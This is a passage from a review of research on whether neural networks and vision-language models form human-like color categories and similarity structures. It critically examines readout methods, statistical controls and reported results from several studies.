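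They suspected that this simplicity came from using separate words, so they tried making the messages more continuous. A discrete message is a list of 1,024 numbers in which one number is 1 and the rest are 0. In some runs, the speaker could send blends of several words during training, and a setting called temperature controlled how mixed the blends were. After training, every speaker had to use single words. Networks trained with discrete messages developed the simplest systems. The systems became more complex as the training messages became more continuous, and at the highest temperature they were also clearly less efficient.

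This matters for vision models because their embeddings are continuous. No part of the network has to reduce a color to one of a few words before passing it on, so the theory gives little reason to expect color categories inside an embedding. Clustering the embeddings or training a new layer to sort colors adds discrete labels from outside, so an efficient set of categories may come from that step rather than from the model. Models trained on captions are a partial exception, since captions consist of discrete words.

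Language models can also produce efficient color terms. In the study by Imel and Zaslavsky, larger models trained to follow instructions tended to produce terms that were more efficient and closer to English. Such models are trained on a great deal of English, so they could have copied the efficiency along with the words. Imel and Zaslavsky therefore had models learn made-up words for colors and pass them on over several rounds, as Xu and colleagues had done with people. These naming systems started out random and became more efficient, which makes copying a less likely explanation, but the models had already been trained on human color descriptions.

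### Efficient but unlike any language

An efficient color naming system need not resemble a human one. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, generated 100 artificial systems for each number of categories from three to ten. They picked color chips at random as category centers and named every other chip according to its distance from the centers. All the systems were about as complex as human languages and tended to be more efficient, but 38% of them were far from every language in the survey, with a normalized information distance of at least 0.29.

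A model's efficiency is therefore weak evidence that it has human categories. The random systems also provide a baseline for similarity scores. A tester can generate many random systems with the same number of categories as the model and check how often they match the language as well as the model does.

Carlsson and colleagues found that convexity isn't enough to explain a match either. A category is convex if any color between two of its members also belongs to it, and human color categories are commonly thought to have this property. The researchers cut the color chart into vertical strips, so that each category depended only on hue. The strips were highly convex, and a network learned them as easily as the color categories of real languages, but they were not especially efficient and were designed to be unlike human systems.

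Combining learning with communication brought the artificial systems closer to human ones. In each generation, a new speaker network learned from examples that the previous speaker had named, played a color game with a listener, and then named examples for the next generation. When Carlsson and colleagues started this process from 302 of the efficient but unfamiliar systems, the average distance to the nearest human language fell from 0.38 to 0.25. Learning without communication produced systems that were often too simple, and about 6% of them ended with one word for everything. Communication without repeated learning produced systems that were often more complex than any in the survey.

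Networks that start with human categories can lose them and still perform a task well. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) first trained networks on English color names from a game between people, then had the networks play the game with each other. The networks communicated successfully, but their categories became irregular and much less convex. A speaker that played with many listeners kept more compact categories, probably because private conventions with one partner no longer worked.

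### Does efficiency explain the categories?

The main evidence that efficiency explains color categories is that one formula accounts well for many unrelated languages. Zaslavsky and colleagues adjusted a single number for each language and predicted color systems that closely resembled the real ones. The communicating networks add a possible cause, since they became efficient without any instruction to keep their vocabularies simple.

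However, the formula relies on information about people. Its distances between colors come from CIELAB, which approximates human vision, and its estimate of how often people need to refer to each color comes from human naming data. Leaving out the language under test prevents direct copying, but patterns common to most languages still enter through the others. The formula also describes an end state but not how a language would reach it. Languages with three color terms suggest that this process matters. Their systems differ from the optimal one, and in simulations by Carlsson and colleagues, most three-term systems ended up closer to the human pattern than to the optimum, the reverse of what efficiency alone would predict.

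Another possible explanation is that color categories exist because they help people recognize and choose things, and that words came later. Telling ripe fruit from leaves is useful even to someone who never talks about color. Categories that serve many such purposes would group similar colors together and make finer distinctions among the colors of important objects, as efficient naming also predicts. The network that de Vries and colleagues trained to recognize objects never had to name a color for a listener, so human-like boundaries in it would fit this explanation at least as well as efficient naming.

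The two accounts differ most when a single task dominates. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passenger who has two words for telling an inattentive driver the angle of the steering wheel. The most useful words for keeping the car on the road would mean "straight" and "veering", with "straight" covering only a narrow range of angles. The most informative pair would divide the circle in half. As the safe range narrows, the useful words convey less about the angle in general.

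Tucker and colleagues trained networks to balance usefulness, informativeness and complexity, and obtained human-like color systems. Because they built in all three pressures, their result shows that the combination can produce such systems, but it doesn't show that human color systems arose this way.

An experimenter could test the explanations against each other by training a network on objects that differ mainly within one efficient category, such as many kinds of fruit in slightly different greens. If a boundary appeared among the greens, usefulness for recognition would be the better explanation. Ordinary photo collections contain so many kinds of objects that no single color difference matters most, so a network trained on them can't show which explanation is better.

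## Finding color boundaries in networks trained on images

A network trained only to label photographs cannot name colors. To find its color categories, an experimenter has to attach a readout to it, and the categories should come from the network rather than the readout.

Almost any grouping of colors can look human if the method used to extract it from a model is too loose. In *Vision Transformers Exhibit Human-Like Biases*, Bahador (2025) fine-tuned a vision model to estimate the angles of colored lines, then grouped the colors by the size of the model's errors. Bahador concluded that the groups aligned with human categories. Blue was grouped with purple, and green with teal, but another group contained cyan, yellow, white, pink and orange. The model can also make equally large angle errors on two colors without treating them as alike.

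Two other studies used stricter readouts. One shifted the readout's training colors and looked for borders that stayed in place. The other tested which of two typical colors a network groups with a third.

### Borders that stay put

De Vries and colleagues started with ResNet-18, an 18-layer network trained to label objects in ImageNet. They replaced its last layer and trained only the new one to sort pictures of the word "color" by the color of the letters. The training colors came from a few narrow bands, evenly spaced around the HSV hue circle and together covering a fifth of it. They then showed the network 60 pictures in each of 100 hues from the whole circle, found its most common classification for each hue, and defined a border as a place where that classification changes.

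One such border means little, because the new layer has to switch answers somewhere between two bands. De Vries and colleagues therefore shifted the bands around the circle in 150 small steps. Suppose two bands are centered at 100° and 160°. If the network has no border of its own between them, the answer should change near 130°, and near 150° after the bands shift by 20°. If the network has a border at 140°, the answer should change near 140° both times.

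The researchers did this with four to nine bands, for 900 trainings in all, and counted how often a border fell on each hue. Many borders stayed roughly where they were as the bands moved. A peak-finding program found seven hues where borders clustered, but the peaks differed in strength, so seven is an estimate. The peak between green and turquoise was not sharp, and a reviewer thought the one between red and orange looked "willfully placed". De Vries and colleagues replied that the red-orange border reappeared when they repeated the experiment with the same kind of network, in several deeper networks, and in a test that controlled for brightness.

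To measure how fixed the borders were, the researchers compared every pair of trainings that had the same number of bands. They slid one set of answers around the hue circle until it best matched the other, and recorded how far it had moved. The answers should need little sliding if the borders are fixed, but as much as the bands had moved if the borders follow the bands. The researchers compared these distances with those from two simulations. In the categorical simulation, they trained a network from scratch on the seven categories they had found. In the shifting simulation, the borders moved exactly with the bands. The real distances overlapped 74% with the categorical simulation and 48% with the shifting one.

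The real network differed significantly from both simulations (p < 0.0001), so its borders are only partly fixed. The 48% figure also overstates how closely the shifting simulation matches the real network, since even freely moving borders sometimes line up after little sliding.

### Three further checks on the network

If the borders enclose real categories, the network should quickly learn to give one label to two colors from the same category, and take longer when a border separates them. De Vries and colleagues turned this into a search that did not use the border positions they had already found:

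1. Place seven borders at random on the hue circle, and make 100 such sets.
2. For each set, train a new last layer briefly. Each segment between two borders gets one label, and its training colors come from two narrow bands, one just inside each end.
3. Rank the sets by how well the network has learned the labels.
4. Keep the best ten, and make 90 new sets by recombining borders, mostly from the better sets.
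5. Repeat for 40 generations.

In 12 runs, the search placed its borders close to the earlier ones, except for the border between green and turquoise. The search can't confirm that there are seven borders, because the researchers fixed that number in advance. When a reviewer raised this, the researchers replied that if the number could vary, the search would settle on the fewest borders allowed, since a network with only one label is always right.

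The second check used busier pictures, with three words in the target color, two in random colors, and a random background. Errors were fewest for target colors in the middle of a category and increased toward the borders.

In the third experiment, the researchers colored in simple drawings of 14 kinds of object, such as apples, ducks and submarines. They trained a new last layer on drawings in which each kind had its own narrow range of color, with two kinds in each color category, and then changed the colors. The network usually still recognized a drawing when its new color was in the same category, but in most cases accuracy fell steeply once the color crossed a border. Within a category, the network apparently used shape to tell the two kinds apart. The borders therefore affect how it classifies drawings of objects as well as colored words.

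### Comparing the borders with people's

Ten people, including two of the study's authors, did a similar task on an iPad. Each trial showed a colored ring and seven colored discs, and the person tapped the disc closest in color to the ring. Each person completed 1,225 trials, one for each combination of 35 ring colors and 35 positions of the discs' hues. The seven hues were always evenly spaced around the whole hue circle, so shifting them did not shift the range of colors shown. This avoids the problem in the virtual-reality game with colored sabers, where boundaries shifted partway with the range.

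People's borders also tended to stay in place. As in the network, categories were narrow between red and yellow and widest in the greens. De Vries and colleagues conclude that the borders agree "to a large degree", though they told the reviewers that the match was not exact. Their statistical test showed that the ten people agreed with one another (p < 10⁻⁶), but it did not measure whether the people agreed with the network.

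The similar widths are weak evidence, because color changes more visibly over some parts of the HSV circle than others. Pure yellow is 60° from both pure red and pure green in HSV, but in CIELAB it is about 114 units from red and only about 66 from green. Any system that divided the circle into equal visible steps would therefore have narrower categories between red and yellow than between yellow and green. The exact positions of the borders are better evidence, and scoring them against a simple CIELAB control would have strengthened the comparison.

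### Choosing the odd one out

Akbarinia (2025), in *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*, tested 28 networks with a different readout. Two had learned object labels from ImageNet, two were versions of CLIP, which learns from images and captions, and 24 had each learned a different visual task. For each frozen network, Akbarinia trained a linear probe to pick the odd one out of four pictures that were identical except that one had a different color. The training colors were random, so this stage taught the probe no categories.

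In the test, two of the four pictures showed the same Munsell chip, and the other two showed the typical colors of two categories, such as red and pink. If the probe picked red as the odd one out, the chip counted as closer to pink. Akbarinia ran all 28 pairings of eight categories (red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple, pink and brown) with 2,904 shapes and two arrangements, or 162,624 trials per chip, and assigned each chip to the category that won most often. Because CLIP can also match pictures to text, Akbarinia also gave it eight sentences, such as "This is a red shape", and took the one it rated most likely.

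The human standard was a set of 209 chips that two studies had assigned to the eight categories. The agreement results below use the best of six layers for each readout that used a probe.

| System | Agreement with the human categories |
|---|---|
| Random choice among eight categories | 12.5% |
| Lowest of the 24 task networks | 16% |
| Nearest typical color in RGB, without a network | 68% |
| Better of the two ImageNet networks | 76% |
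| Highest of the 24 task networks | 82% |
| CLIP, images only | 89% |
| CLIP, images matched to sentences | 95% |

Akbarinia's summaries give higher figures for vision-only networks than the detailed results do. The abstract gives about 80%, the list of key findings gives over 80% with ImageNet networks as the example, and the project page, *Categorical Colour Perception in artificial networks*, gives 85%. In the detailed results, the ImageNet networks reach at most 76%, and only the best of the 24 task networks exceeds 80%. Akbarinia also reports that CLIP's image side improves on vision-only networks by 16%, but the gap between 76% and 89% is 13 percentage points. The claim that vision supplies 80% of human color categories and language the other 20% therefore oversimplifies the data.

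The RGB rule, which gives each chip the category whose typical color is nearest in RGB, is a more serious problem for that claim. It matched people on 68% of chips, the same as one of the two ImageNet networks, and the better network was only eight points higher. Other color spaces, including CIELAB, did about as well as RGB. In Akbarinia's defense, the RGB rule's agreement dropped to a third when only high-confidence answers counted, while the networks' agreement hardly changed. But a distance has no natural level of confidence, so the size of this drop depends on how one converts distances into confidence.

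The 209 chips also leave out about a third of the colored chips on the chart, mostly ones that lie between the chosen categories. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* found much lower agreement on the full chart than on typical chips, so agreement could also be lower here if the missing chips were included. Akbarinia's own graded comparison, which correlated the networks' answers with how consistently British and German adults named colors, supports this possibility. The correlation was 0.65 for CLIP with sentences, 0.63 for CLIP's image side, and 0.35 for the ImageNet networks, compared with 0.67 between the British and German speakers. By this measure, the ImageNet networks are much further behind CLIP than their 76% suggests.

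### The training task matters

To test whether the colors in photographs are enough to produce color categories, De Vries and colleagues trained another ResNet-18 on the same ImageNet photographs, but only to tell natural scenes from man-made ones. A few of this network's color borders stayed in place, but they did not divide the hue circle in a human-like way.

Akbarinia also tested 24 networks that had the same design and had learned from the same roughly four million pictures, mostly of indoor scenes, but were trained for different tasks. The networks for object classification and other tasks that involve meaning agreed best with people. Those for three-dimensional tasks, such as estimating depth, agreed moderately well. Those for two-dimensional tasks, such as removing noise or finding edges in the flat image, stayed near chance. Even among networks that find edges, the one for edges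 in three-dimensional space had human-like categories, while the one for edges in the flat image did not.

The two studies disagree about scenes. Akbarinia lists scene classification among the tasks that produce human-like categories, which also counts against a special link between color categories and object recognition. The studies may disagree because separating natural from man-made scenes takes only two labels. A network may be able to do that using little color, whereas finer distinctions between scenes may require more.

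The results for two-dimensional tasks are also hard to explain. Akbarinia suggests that these tasks depend on fine differences between pixels, so coarse color categories would not help. But a network that preserved its pixel values should have scored about 68%, as the RGB rule did, and these networks scored near chance. Igali and Shamoi also found that two masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures, matched human categories about as well as any other model they tested, so learning to rebuild images doesn't always prevent human-like categories. The readout, the network's design or the indoor pictures may have contributed to the low scores.

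### What captions add

CLIP's image encoder outscored the ImageNet networks even though Akbarinia tested it without any text. Akbarinia infers that language shapes color categories during learning but is not needed to use them afterward. In one example, a middle layer of a network divided a picture of a rainbow much as people do but grouped nearly all the pink with purple. Matching the picture to sentences separated pink from purple.

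*Alignment and Refinement*, a conference poster by Gokan and Shapiro (2026), compares 21 networks, some trained on images alone and others on images and language. Gokan and Shapiro showed each network pairs of color patches that differed only in hue, measured how differently each layer responded to the two patches, and used these differences to estimate which hues lay at the centers of categories. Networks trained with language developed similar color categories after very little training, and their categories changed more gradually from layer to layer. Gokan and Shapiro conclude that language strengthens small existing distinctions but adds no new ones.

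Igali and Shamoi's data weakly support the idea that language strengthens color categories. On a scale where higher values mean more compact categories, their five models trained with language scored 0.10 to 0.18 and their four trained on images alone scored 0.07 to 0.09, but the margins of error overlap.

Neither CLIP's higher scores nor the poster isolates the effect of language. CLIP learned from a different and far larger set of pictures than the ImageNet networks did, and more varied pictures might improve color categories even without captions. A fair comparison would involve training one network design on the same pictures three times: with captions, with the color words removed from the captions, and with no captions.

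A better test of the claim that language adds no categories would use captions whose color words divide the color range in an unusual place. English mostly names categories that are common across languages, so a network trained on images may already have traces of them. Berinmo, however, has a border that runs through the colors English speakers call green. If a network developed that border only after training on Berinmo captions, language would have created it.

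The three studies' findings also differ on where in a network categories appear. In a reply to reviewers, de Vries and colleagues report that the first layer of their network already reflects the categories strongly. Akbarinia found no category effect in the first layer tested, the best agreement in the middle layers, and a decline toward the end. Gokan and Shapiro found that the first layers of most networks share categories centered on cyan, magenta and yellow, which they attribute to the colors of the input. English has no basic term for cyan or magenta, so a category in an early layer isn't necessarily a human one. Gokan and Shapiro also report that residual networks, which include ResNets, have systematically different categories in the first layer. De Vries and colleagues relied mainly on ResNets, as did Akbarinia (26 of 28 networks), so some of their results may be specific to that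 design.

### Were the networks really without language?

Editors asked de Vries and colleagues to weaken claims in their paper such as "categories can emerge independent of language development". One reviewer had asked, "Aren't the object labels part of language acquisition?" The researchers replied that their network classifies objects but never has to communicate about color, and that it exchanges no messages with another network. In the published version, they conclude that categories can develop without color naming, which is a narrower claim than saying they can develop without language.

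Even the narrower claim has a gap, because object labels record how people divide things, sometimes by color. ImageNet, for example, has separate classes for red foxes and gray foxes, and others for the green mamba and the little blue heron. The network receives only a number for each class, but people chose the classes, and many of those people had color words for the differences. A network that learns to separate these classes could therefore learn some human color distinctions.

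Three results suggest that object labels don't fully explain why some networks divide colors as people do. The network that sorted natural from man-made scenes also learned from human labels, but it lacked human-like borders. Akbarinia's networks for depth and other three-dimensional tasks learned to predict distances and surfaces rather than nouns, yet their categories were moderately human-like. In Igali and Shamoi's tests, the four models trained on images alone scored 0.28 to 0.36 on the adjusted Rand index, and the two trained on object labels scored 0.29 and 0.33, so labels made no clear difference to the match. However, those scores were not corrected for distances between colors, so the models may share a color geometry with people rather than categories.

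Photographs reflect human choices even when nobody labels them. Cameras record three color channels so that the picture will look right to human eyes. People decide what to photograph, and many of the objects are painted or dyed in colors that people chose. A reviewer asked de Vries and colleagues how far man-made colored objects could explain the color borders they found. The researchers had looked for color differences between objects and backgrounds in ImageNet and found no clear ones, perhaps because the boxes that mark the objects also contain much of the background. Clustering the pixels of the photographs, the kind of control described in the previous section, reproduced some of the borders.

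They also trained a network on photographs after rotating each one's hues by a random angle. It developed no clear borders, which shows that the colors of the training pictures matter. But random rotation both makes all hues about equally common and breaks the link between objects and their colors, so that a banana is as likely to be blue as yellow. The result can't show which of these changes removed the borders. An untrained network with random weights produced noisy borders that still had some tendency to stay in place, so part of the effect may come from the network's design.

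**Preset categories** are mainly a problem for Akbarinia's probe. It sorts chips into eight English categories, and each category's typical color is the average of the chips people assigned to it. The probe would put every chip on one side or the other of a yellow-green border even if the network had no such border. The RGB rule has no categories and still reaches 68% when it starts from these human averages. The shifting bands of de Vries and colleagues are better in this respect because their positions do not come from human color names.

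A simple calculation suggests that the hue circle doesn't create the borders alone, even though it follows the edges of the RGB cube. Suppose there are six bands, centered at 30°, 90° and so on, and each hue goes to the band whose center is nearest in RGB. One border then lies at 60°, which is pure yellow. If the bands shift by 30°, that border also shifts by 30°, to 90°. As further evidence, the researchers found no clear borders when they used the same hue circle to test the network trained on randomly rotated hues.

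Brightness also changes around this circle, so a network might have separated yellow from blue by brightness. De Vries and colleagues repeated the test with varied backgrounds and distracting differences in brightness, and the borders fell in similar but not identical places. A second hue circle, taken from a flat slice through the RGB cube, gave noisier borders. The main circle contains only the most vivid colors, so the test leaves out all dull colors, including brown and gray, and most light and dark ones.

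### A cleaner test

A better test of whether categories can form without language would start with some of the many networks now available that were trained on images alone. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026) compares about 50 models, including several kinds trained this way. Existing networks differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, so the experimenter should also train some from scratch with the same design and the same images.

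The pictures could come from places with few painted or dyed objects. The experimenter could also swap colors between photographs to separate the two effects of random rotation. Each hue would stay as common as before but no longer go with particular objects. If the color boundaries survived, the overall mix of colors would be enough to produce them; otherwise, the network would need the link between colors and objects.

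Shifting bands are a better basis for the readout than typical colors chosen by people. The bands should be evenly spaced in CIELAB, and the test colors should include dull, light and dark ones. The experimenter should also apply the same readout to plain RGB values, CIELAB coordinates and an untrained network. Borders would count as learned only if they are more stable in the trained network than in these controls.

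The last step is to compare the network's color boundaries with those of individual speakers of many languages. If they match only the boundaries of English, the experimenter should suspect that the network picked up English speakers' habits from its training images. A match with boundaries that recur across unrelated languages would be better evidence that vision alone can produce them.

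## Comparing color similarity and discrimination in models and people

Two networks can put the boundary between green and blue at the same hue, yet one may represent all greens almost identically while the other keeps them well apart. Researchers study such differences by comparing how similar people judge two colors to be with how similarly a model represents them, or by comparing the smallest color difference each can detect. Some have concluded that models organize colors very differently from people, and others that the two match closely. These conclusions depend heavily on the measure, the pictures and the part of the model tested.

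### Correlating two tables of differences

Representational similarity analysis compares two systems by correlating their tables of pairwise differences between the same stimuli. For colors it works as follows.

1. Choose a set of colors and show them to both people and the model.
2. For every pair of colors, record how different each system finds them. People can rate the pairs, and the model's difference is usually the cosine distance between its two embeddings. The 330 chips of the Munsell chart make 54,285 pairs.
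3. Rank the pairs in each table from most similar to most different.
4. Correlate the two sets of ranks.

An invented example with four colors has six pairs.

| Pair | People's rating (0 to 7) | Rank | Model's cosine distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange-yellow | 1.5 | 1 | 0.08 | 2 |
| Red-orange | 2 | 2 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Yellow-green | 3 | 3 | 0.15 | 4 |
| Red-yellow | 4 | 4 | 0.12 | 3 |
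| Orange-green | 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 5 |
| Red-green | 7 | 6 | 0.30 | 6 |

When there are no ties, the correlation between ranks (Spearman's ρ) is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (m³ − m),

where m is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Here Σd² is 4 and m is 6, so ρ is 0.89. Because the method uses only ranks of differences, ratings and embeddings don't need a common unit, and the experimenter doesn't need to know which numbers in an embedding represent redness.

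High correlations with human similarity judgments are easy to get. Any system that puts red near orange and far from green will match human judgments on many color pairs, and a formula for color distance does that without any training.

### Taking out plain color distance

A partial correlation shows how much of a match remains once color distance is accounted for. The experimenter makes a third table, with the distance between each pair of colors in a color space, and calculates

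partial ρ = (ρ(m,h) − ρ(m,c) ρ(h,c)) / √[(1 − ρ(m,c)²)(1 − ρ(h,c)²)],

where m is the model's table, h the human one and c the table of color distances.

Suppose two models both correlate at 0.56 with the human table, which correlates at 0.8 with color distance. If the first model correlates at 0.7 with color distance, its partial correlation with the human table, controlling for color distance, is 0, because the numerator is 0.56 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0. If the second model correlates at only 0.4 with color distance, its partial correlation is 0.44.

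Igali and Shamoi used this control on eleven encoders, the parts of vision models that turn images into embeddings. As the human standard, they used COLIBRI, the graded model of color categories fitted to survey answers. COLIBRI converts a color from RGB to hue, saturation and intensity (HSI), then gives it a degree of membership in each of nine hue categories, four saturation levels and three intensity levels. The color's membership in a combined category is the product of the three degrees. Extremely dark or light colors count as black or white, and barely saturated ones as one of three grays, whatever their hue. COLIBRI therefore has 86 categories, made up of these five neutral ones and the 81 combinations of nine hues, three of the four saturation levels and three intensity levels.

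Each color is therefore a list of 86 numbers, and the difference between two colors is the cosine distance between their lists. Take two colors that differ only in hue and lie between the same two categories. If one belongs to them to degrees of 0.6 and 0.4, and the other to degrees of 0.3 and 0.7, their distance is 0.16. Two colors with no category in common always have a distance of 1, so orange is as far from green as it is from blue. COLIBRI thus shrinks differences within a category and ignores how far apart unrelated colors are. The shrinking should be greater in wide categories. *Perceptual Asymmetry Between Hue Categories* (Kadyrgali, Toganas and colleagues, 2026) uses the same survey data to measure how much hue categories differ in width and in the uncertainty of their boundaries.

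The encoders all had similar category scores, but their correlations with COLIBRI differed. The results for chips drawn as shaded spheres follow.

| Training | Correlation with COLIBRI | After removing CIEDE2000 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (2 encoders) | 0.67 | 0.46 to 0.47 |
| Self-distillation (2) | 0.55 to 0.58 | 0.23 to 0.25 |
| Object labels (2) | 0.46 to 0.56 | 0.16 to 0.24 |
| Images and captions (5) | 0.44 to 0.56 | −0.03 to 0.28 |

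The two reconstruction encoders, both masked autoencoders, led by a clear margin. They also led on flat patches, scoring 0.38 to 0.40, while the rest scored at most 0.30. OpenCLIP, whose correlation of 0.44 disappeared once color distance was removed, had the lowest value in the table.

The masked autoencoders' lead may come from RGB geometry they share with COLIBRI, which is a simpler explanation than human-like categories. COLIBRI calculates its memberships from HSI, a transformation of RGB, and masked autoencoders learn to reconstruct RGB pixels. Igali and Shamoi controlled only for CIEDE2000 distance, which might not capture this shared geometry. Testing the explanation would require also controlling for distance in RGB and HSI.

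The control can also remove too much. CIEDE2000 approximates human vision, so a model that had learned to represent color differences exactly as people see them would lose most of its score. A model with a low partial correlation adds little to ordinary color distance, but it may still resemble people.

### Matching colors without labels

A correlation can be high even if a system gets only the broad arrangement of colors right. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) used a stricter test in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*. They hid the color labels and had an algorithm match the colors of two systems using only the pattern of differences among each system's colors.

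The algorithm, Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, looks for a table Γ in which Γ(i, k) is the weight given to matching color i in one system to color k in the other. In its standard form it minimizes

Σ(i, j, k, l) [D(i, j) − D′(k, l)]² Γ(i, k) Γ(j, l),

where D and D′ are the two tables of differences. The sum is small when pairs that are far apart in one system are matched to pairs that are equally far apart in the other. Afterwards, the researchers reveal the labels and count how many colors the algorithm matched to themselves.

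The human data came from 426 people with typical color vision, who rated pairs drawn from 93 colors. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from color codes written as text.

| Compared with people | Correlation | Colors matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB distance | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB distance | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Chance | 0 | 1.1% |

CIELAB and GPT-4 correlate almost equally well with people, but GPT-4 matches far more colors correctly. GPT-3.5 correlates less well with people than CIELAB does, but it also matches more colors, and many of its errors are near misses. Most of CIELAB's matches are far from the correct color.

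CIELAB may still describe color vision well, because matching can fail abruptly when a structure is nearly symmetrical. If the colors formed a perfect hue circle, the algorithm could rotate the circle by any angle without changing any distances, and nearly every match would be wrong. A high matching rate is therefore good evidence of a detailed resemblance, but a low one could come from a small distortion that makes the wrong rotation fit slightly better.

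Nipun Wickramanayaka and Masafumi Oizumi, who was also on Kawakita's team, used both methods in *Systematic comparison of color representations between humans and deep neural networks* (2025). According to Ehab and colleagues, the pair compared 16 networks with human similarity judgments of 93 colors, and only CLIP models matched the fine structure of those judgments. This seems to contradict Igali and Shamoi's tests, in which the two CLIP models did much worse than the autoencoders.

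However, the two studies compared models with different human standards. Wickramanayaka and Oizumi used how different two colors look to people, including everything a color-distance formula could predict. Igali and Shamoi used the overlap between named categories, and their main score excluded whatever one such formula, CIEDE2000, could predict. CLIP could therefore be the better model of overall similarity while autoencoders agree better with COLIBRI. Controlling for CIEDE2000 doesn't fully explain the different results, because the autoencoders were ahead of CLIP before Igali and Shamoi applied that control. Running the matching algorithm on the autoencoders and the 93 colors would show whether the difference in human standards accounts for the rest.

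### When color distance does better than a network

Some networks predict people's color-similarity judgments worse than a color-distance formula does. Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues (2023), in *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, showed 100 people two pairs of colored tiles at a time and asked which pair was more alike. About 12 people answered each of the 200 questions. The researchers checked how often each model chose the same pair as the majority.

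Three of the four models were neural networks: a ResNet and a vision transformer, both trained to label photographs, and a network trained to copy the style of paintings onto other pictures. The fourth model was not trained. It used wavelets, which are small wave-like patterns of fixed sizes and orientations, and described an image with 48 numbers giving each color channel's average and how strongly each pattern appeared in that channel.

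| Model | All 200 questions | 96 questions with only disputed pairs | 104 other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in a perceptual color space | 73% | Not given | Not given |
| Wavelets | 71% | 67% | 77% |
| Style-transfer network | 66% | 54% | 75% |
| ResNet | 56.5% | 41% | 71% |
| Vision transformer | 46.5% | 39% | 54% |

Nadler and colleagues made 200 pairs of tiles and chose 140 of them, the "disputed" pairs, because the wavelet model and the ResNet strongly disagreed about how similar the tiles were. When two models give opposite answers to a two-choice question, exactly one of them is right, so their scores on such questions must add up to 100%. On the 96 questions made only from disputed pairs, the two scores add up to 107%. The ResNet's 41%, which is worse than guessing, therefore largely follows from the wavelet model's success. On the other questions, the gap was only six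 points. The overall gap of 14.5 points is thus weak evidence of how the models would compare on randomly chosen colors. The six-point gap doesn't come from a fair sample either, since each of those questions includes at least one pair on which the two models agreed.

The wavelet model still did best in a separate test without this selection. Across plain squares of random colors, similarity in the wavelet model correlated at 0.95 with similarity in a perceptual color space, compared with 0.75 for the style network, 0.50 for the ResNet and 0.42 for the transformer. So the networks do distort color distances. For example, Nadler and colleagues found that a light brown and a purple were more alike in the ResNet than a light green and a light yellow, while people consistently said the opposite.

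The wavelet model's success is limited evidence about human vision, because a plain tile has almost no pattern for wavelets to detect and most of what the model records is the average color. The model scored 71%, close to the 73% for color distance alone, and it still scored 69% in RGB. The experiment mainly shows that networks trained to label photographs lose or distort some of the color information in their input. Wavelets were not significantly better than the style network (p = 0.33), so training for a task in which color matters may prevent much of the loss.

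### Discrimination thresholds

A discrimination threshold is the smallest difference between two colors that a person can reliably notice. In 1942, David MacAdam measured these thresholds around several colors and found that they formed ellipses. People notice smaller changes in some directions than in others, and the size and angle of the ellipse vary from color to color.

Ehab and colleagues tested whether more than 50 encoders have similar ellipses. They took 18 reference colors at four levels of chroma and used CIEDE2000 to draw a human ellipse around each. They then sampled 500 colors from a circle twice as wide as the ellipse was long, half of them from inside the ellipse and half from outside. For each encoder, they picked the 250 samples whose embeddings were closest to that of the reference color. If G is the set of samples inside the ellipse and P the set of samples picked, the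 score is

IoU = |G ∩ P| / |G ∪ P|,

or intersection over union, which is 1 for a perfect match. The best encoder, AIM-v2, scored about 0.22 on average. Ehab and colleagues call the agreement "generally weak" and conclude that ordinary training doesn't produce human-like thresholds.

The score doesn't support that conclusion, because random picks would score higher. Of 250 random picks, about 125 would fall inside the ellipse. The picks and the samples inside the ellipse would then include 375 different samples, giving a score of 125/375, or 0.33. A score of 0.22 corresponds to only about 90 correct picks. For one reference color, the number of correct random picks would rarely differ from 125 by more than a dozen, so the best of 50 encoders appears to have done far worse than chance.

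Even a crude model should do well on this test. If the human ellipse were twice as long as it is wide, a model that simply picked the 250 samples nearest the reference color in CIELAB would have about 230 of its picks inside the ellipse and score about 0.86. To score 0.22, an encoder would have to rank many colors outside the ellipse as closer to the reference than colors near the center.

A more likely explanation is that the calculation differed from the one described. If the 500 samples had been spread evenly over the circle, an ellipse of that shape would contain only about 62 of them. Picking the closest 62 would give a chance score of 0.07, so 0.22 would show modest agreement, above chance. Picking 250 anyway would cap the score at 0.25, making 0.22 nearly perfect. Sorting in the wrong order, so that the least similar samples were picked, would also push scores below chance, and would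 reverse the ranking of encoders. A remark by Ehab and colleagues suggests that the calculation did differ. They say that smaller ellipses make high scores easier to get, but in the procedure they describe, the circle shrinks with the ellipse and the number of samples inside stays the same.

The color samples may have added errors. A standard screen can show a blue-green of medium lightness only up to a chroma of about 30, so samples at chroma 60 or 80 would have to be changed before an encoder could receive them. Until someone checks the sampling and the code, the scores aren't enough to conclude that agreement is weak or to rank one kind of training above another.

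Ehab and colleagues also mapped similarity around each reference color, independently of the score. In all the encoders, similarity fell off faster in some directions than in others. For DINOv2 and Perception Encoder, the direction often followed the human ellipse, which is some evidence of a partly human-like shape, though the extent of the similar region usually did not match. Neither the maps nor the score measures how sensitive an encoder is, because cosine distance has no natural point at which a difference becomes noticeable, and the experimenters always picked 250 samples. An encoder ten times as sensitive as people could therefore get the same score as one that matched them.

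CIEDE2000 is also a stand-in for human data. *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds* (Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues, 2025) reports direct measurements of people's thresholds, which would make a better standard.

### Asking the model

A vision-language model can answer questions about colors, so it has a discrimination threshold in the ordinary sense. *Vision Language Models Inherit Human Color Perception*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, reports more than 68,000 trials with Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B. The models picked the odd color out, said whether two colors were the same, or chose which of two colors matched a third. Since they receive exact pixel values, they could in principle detect any difference.

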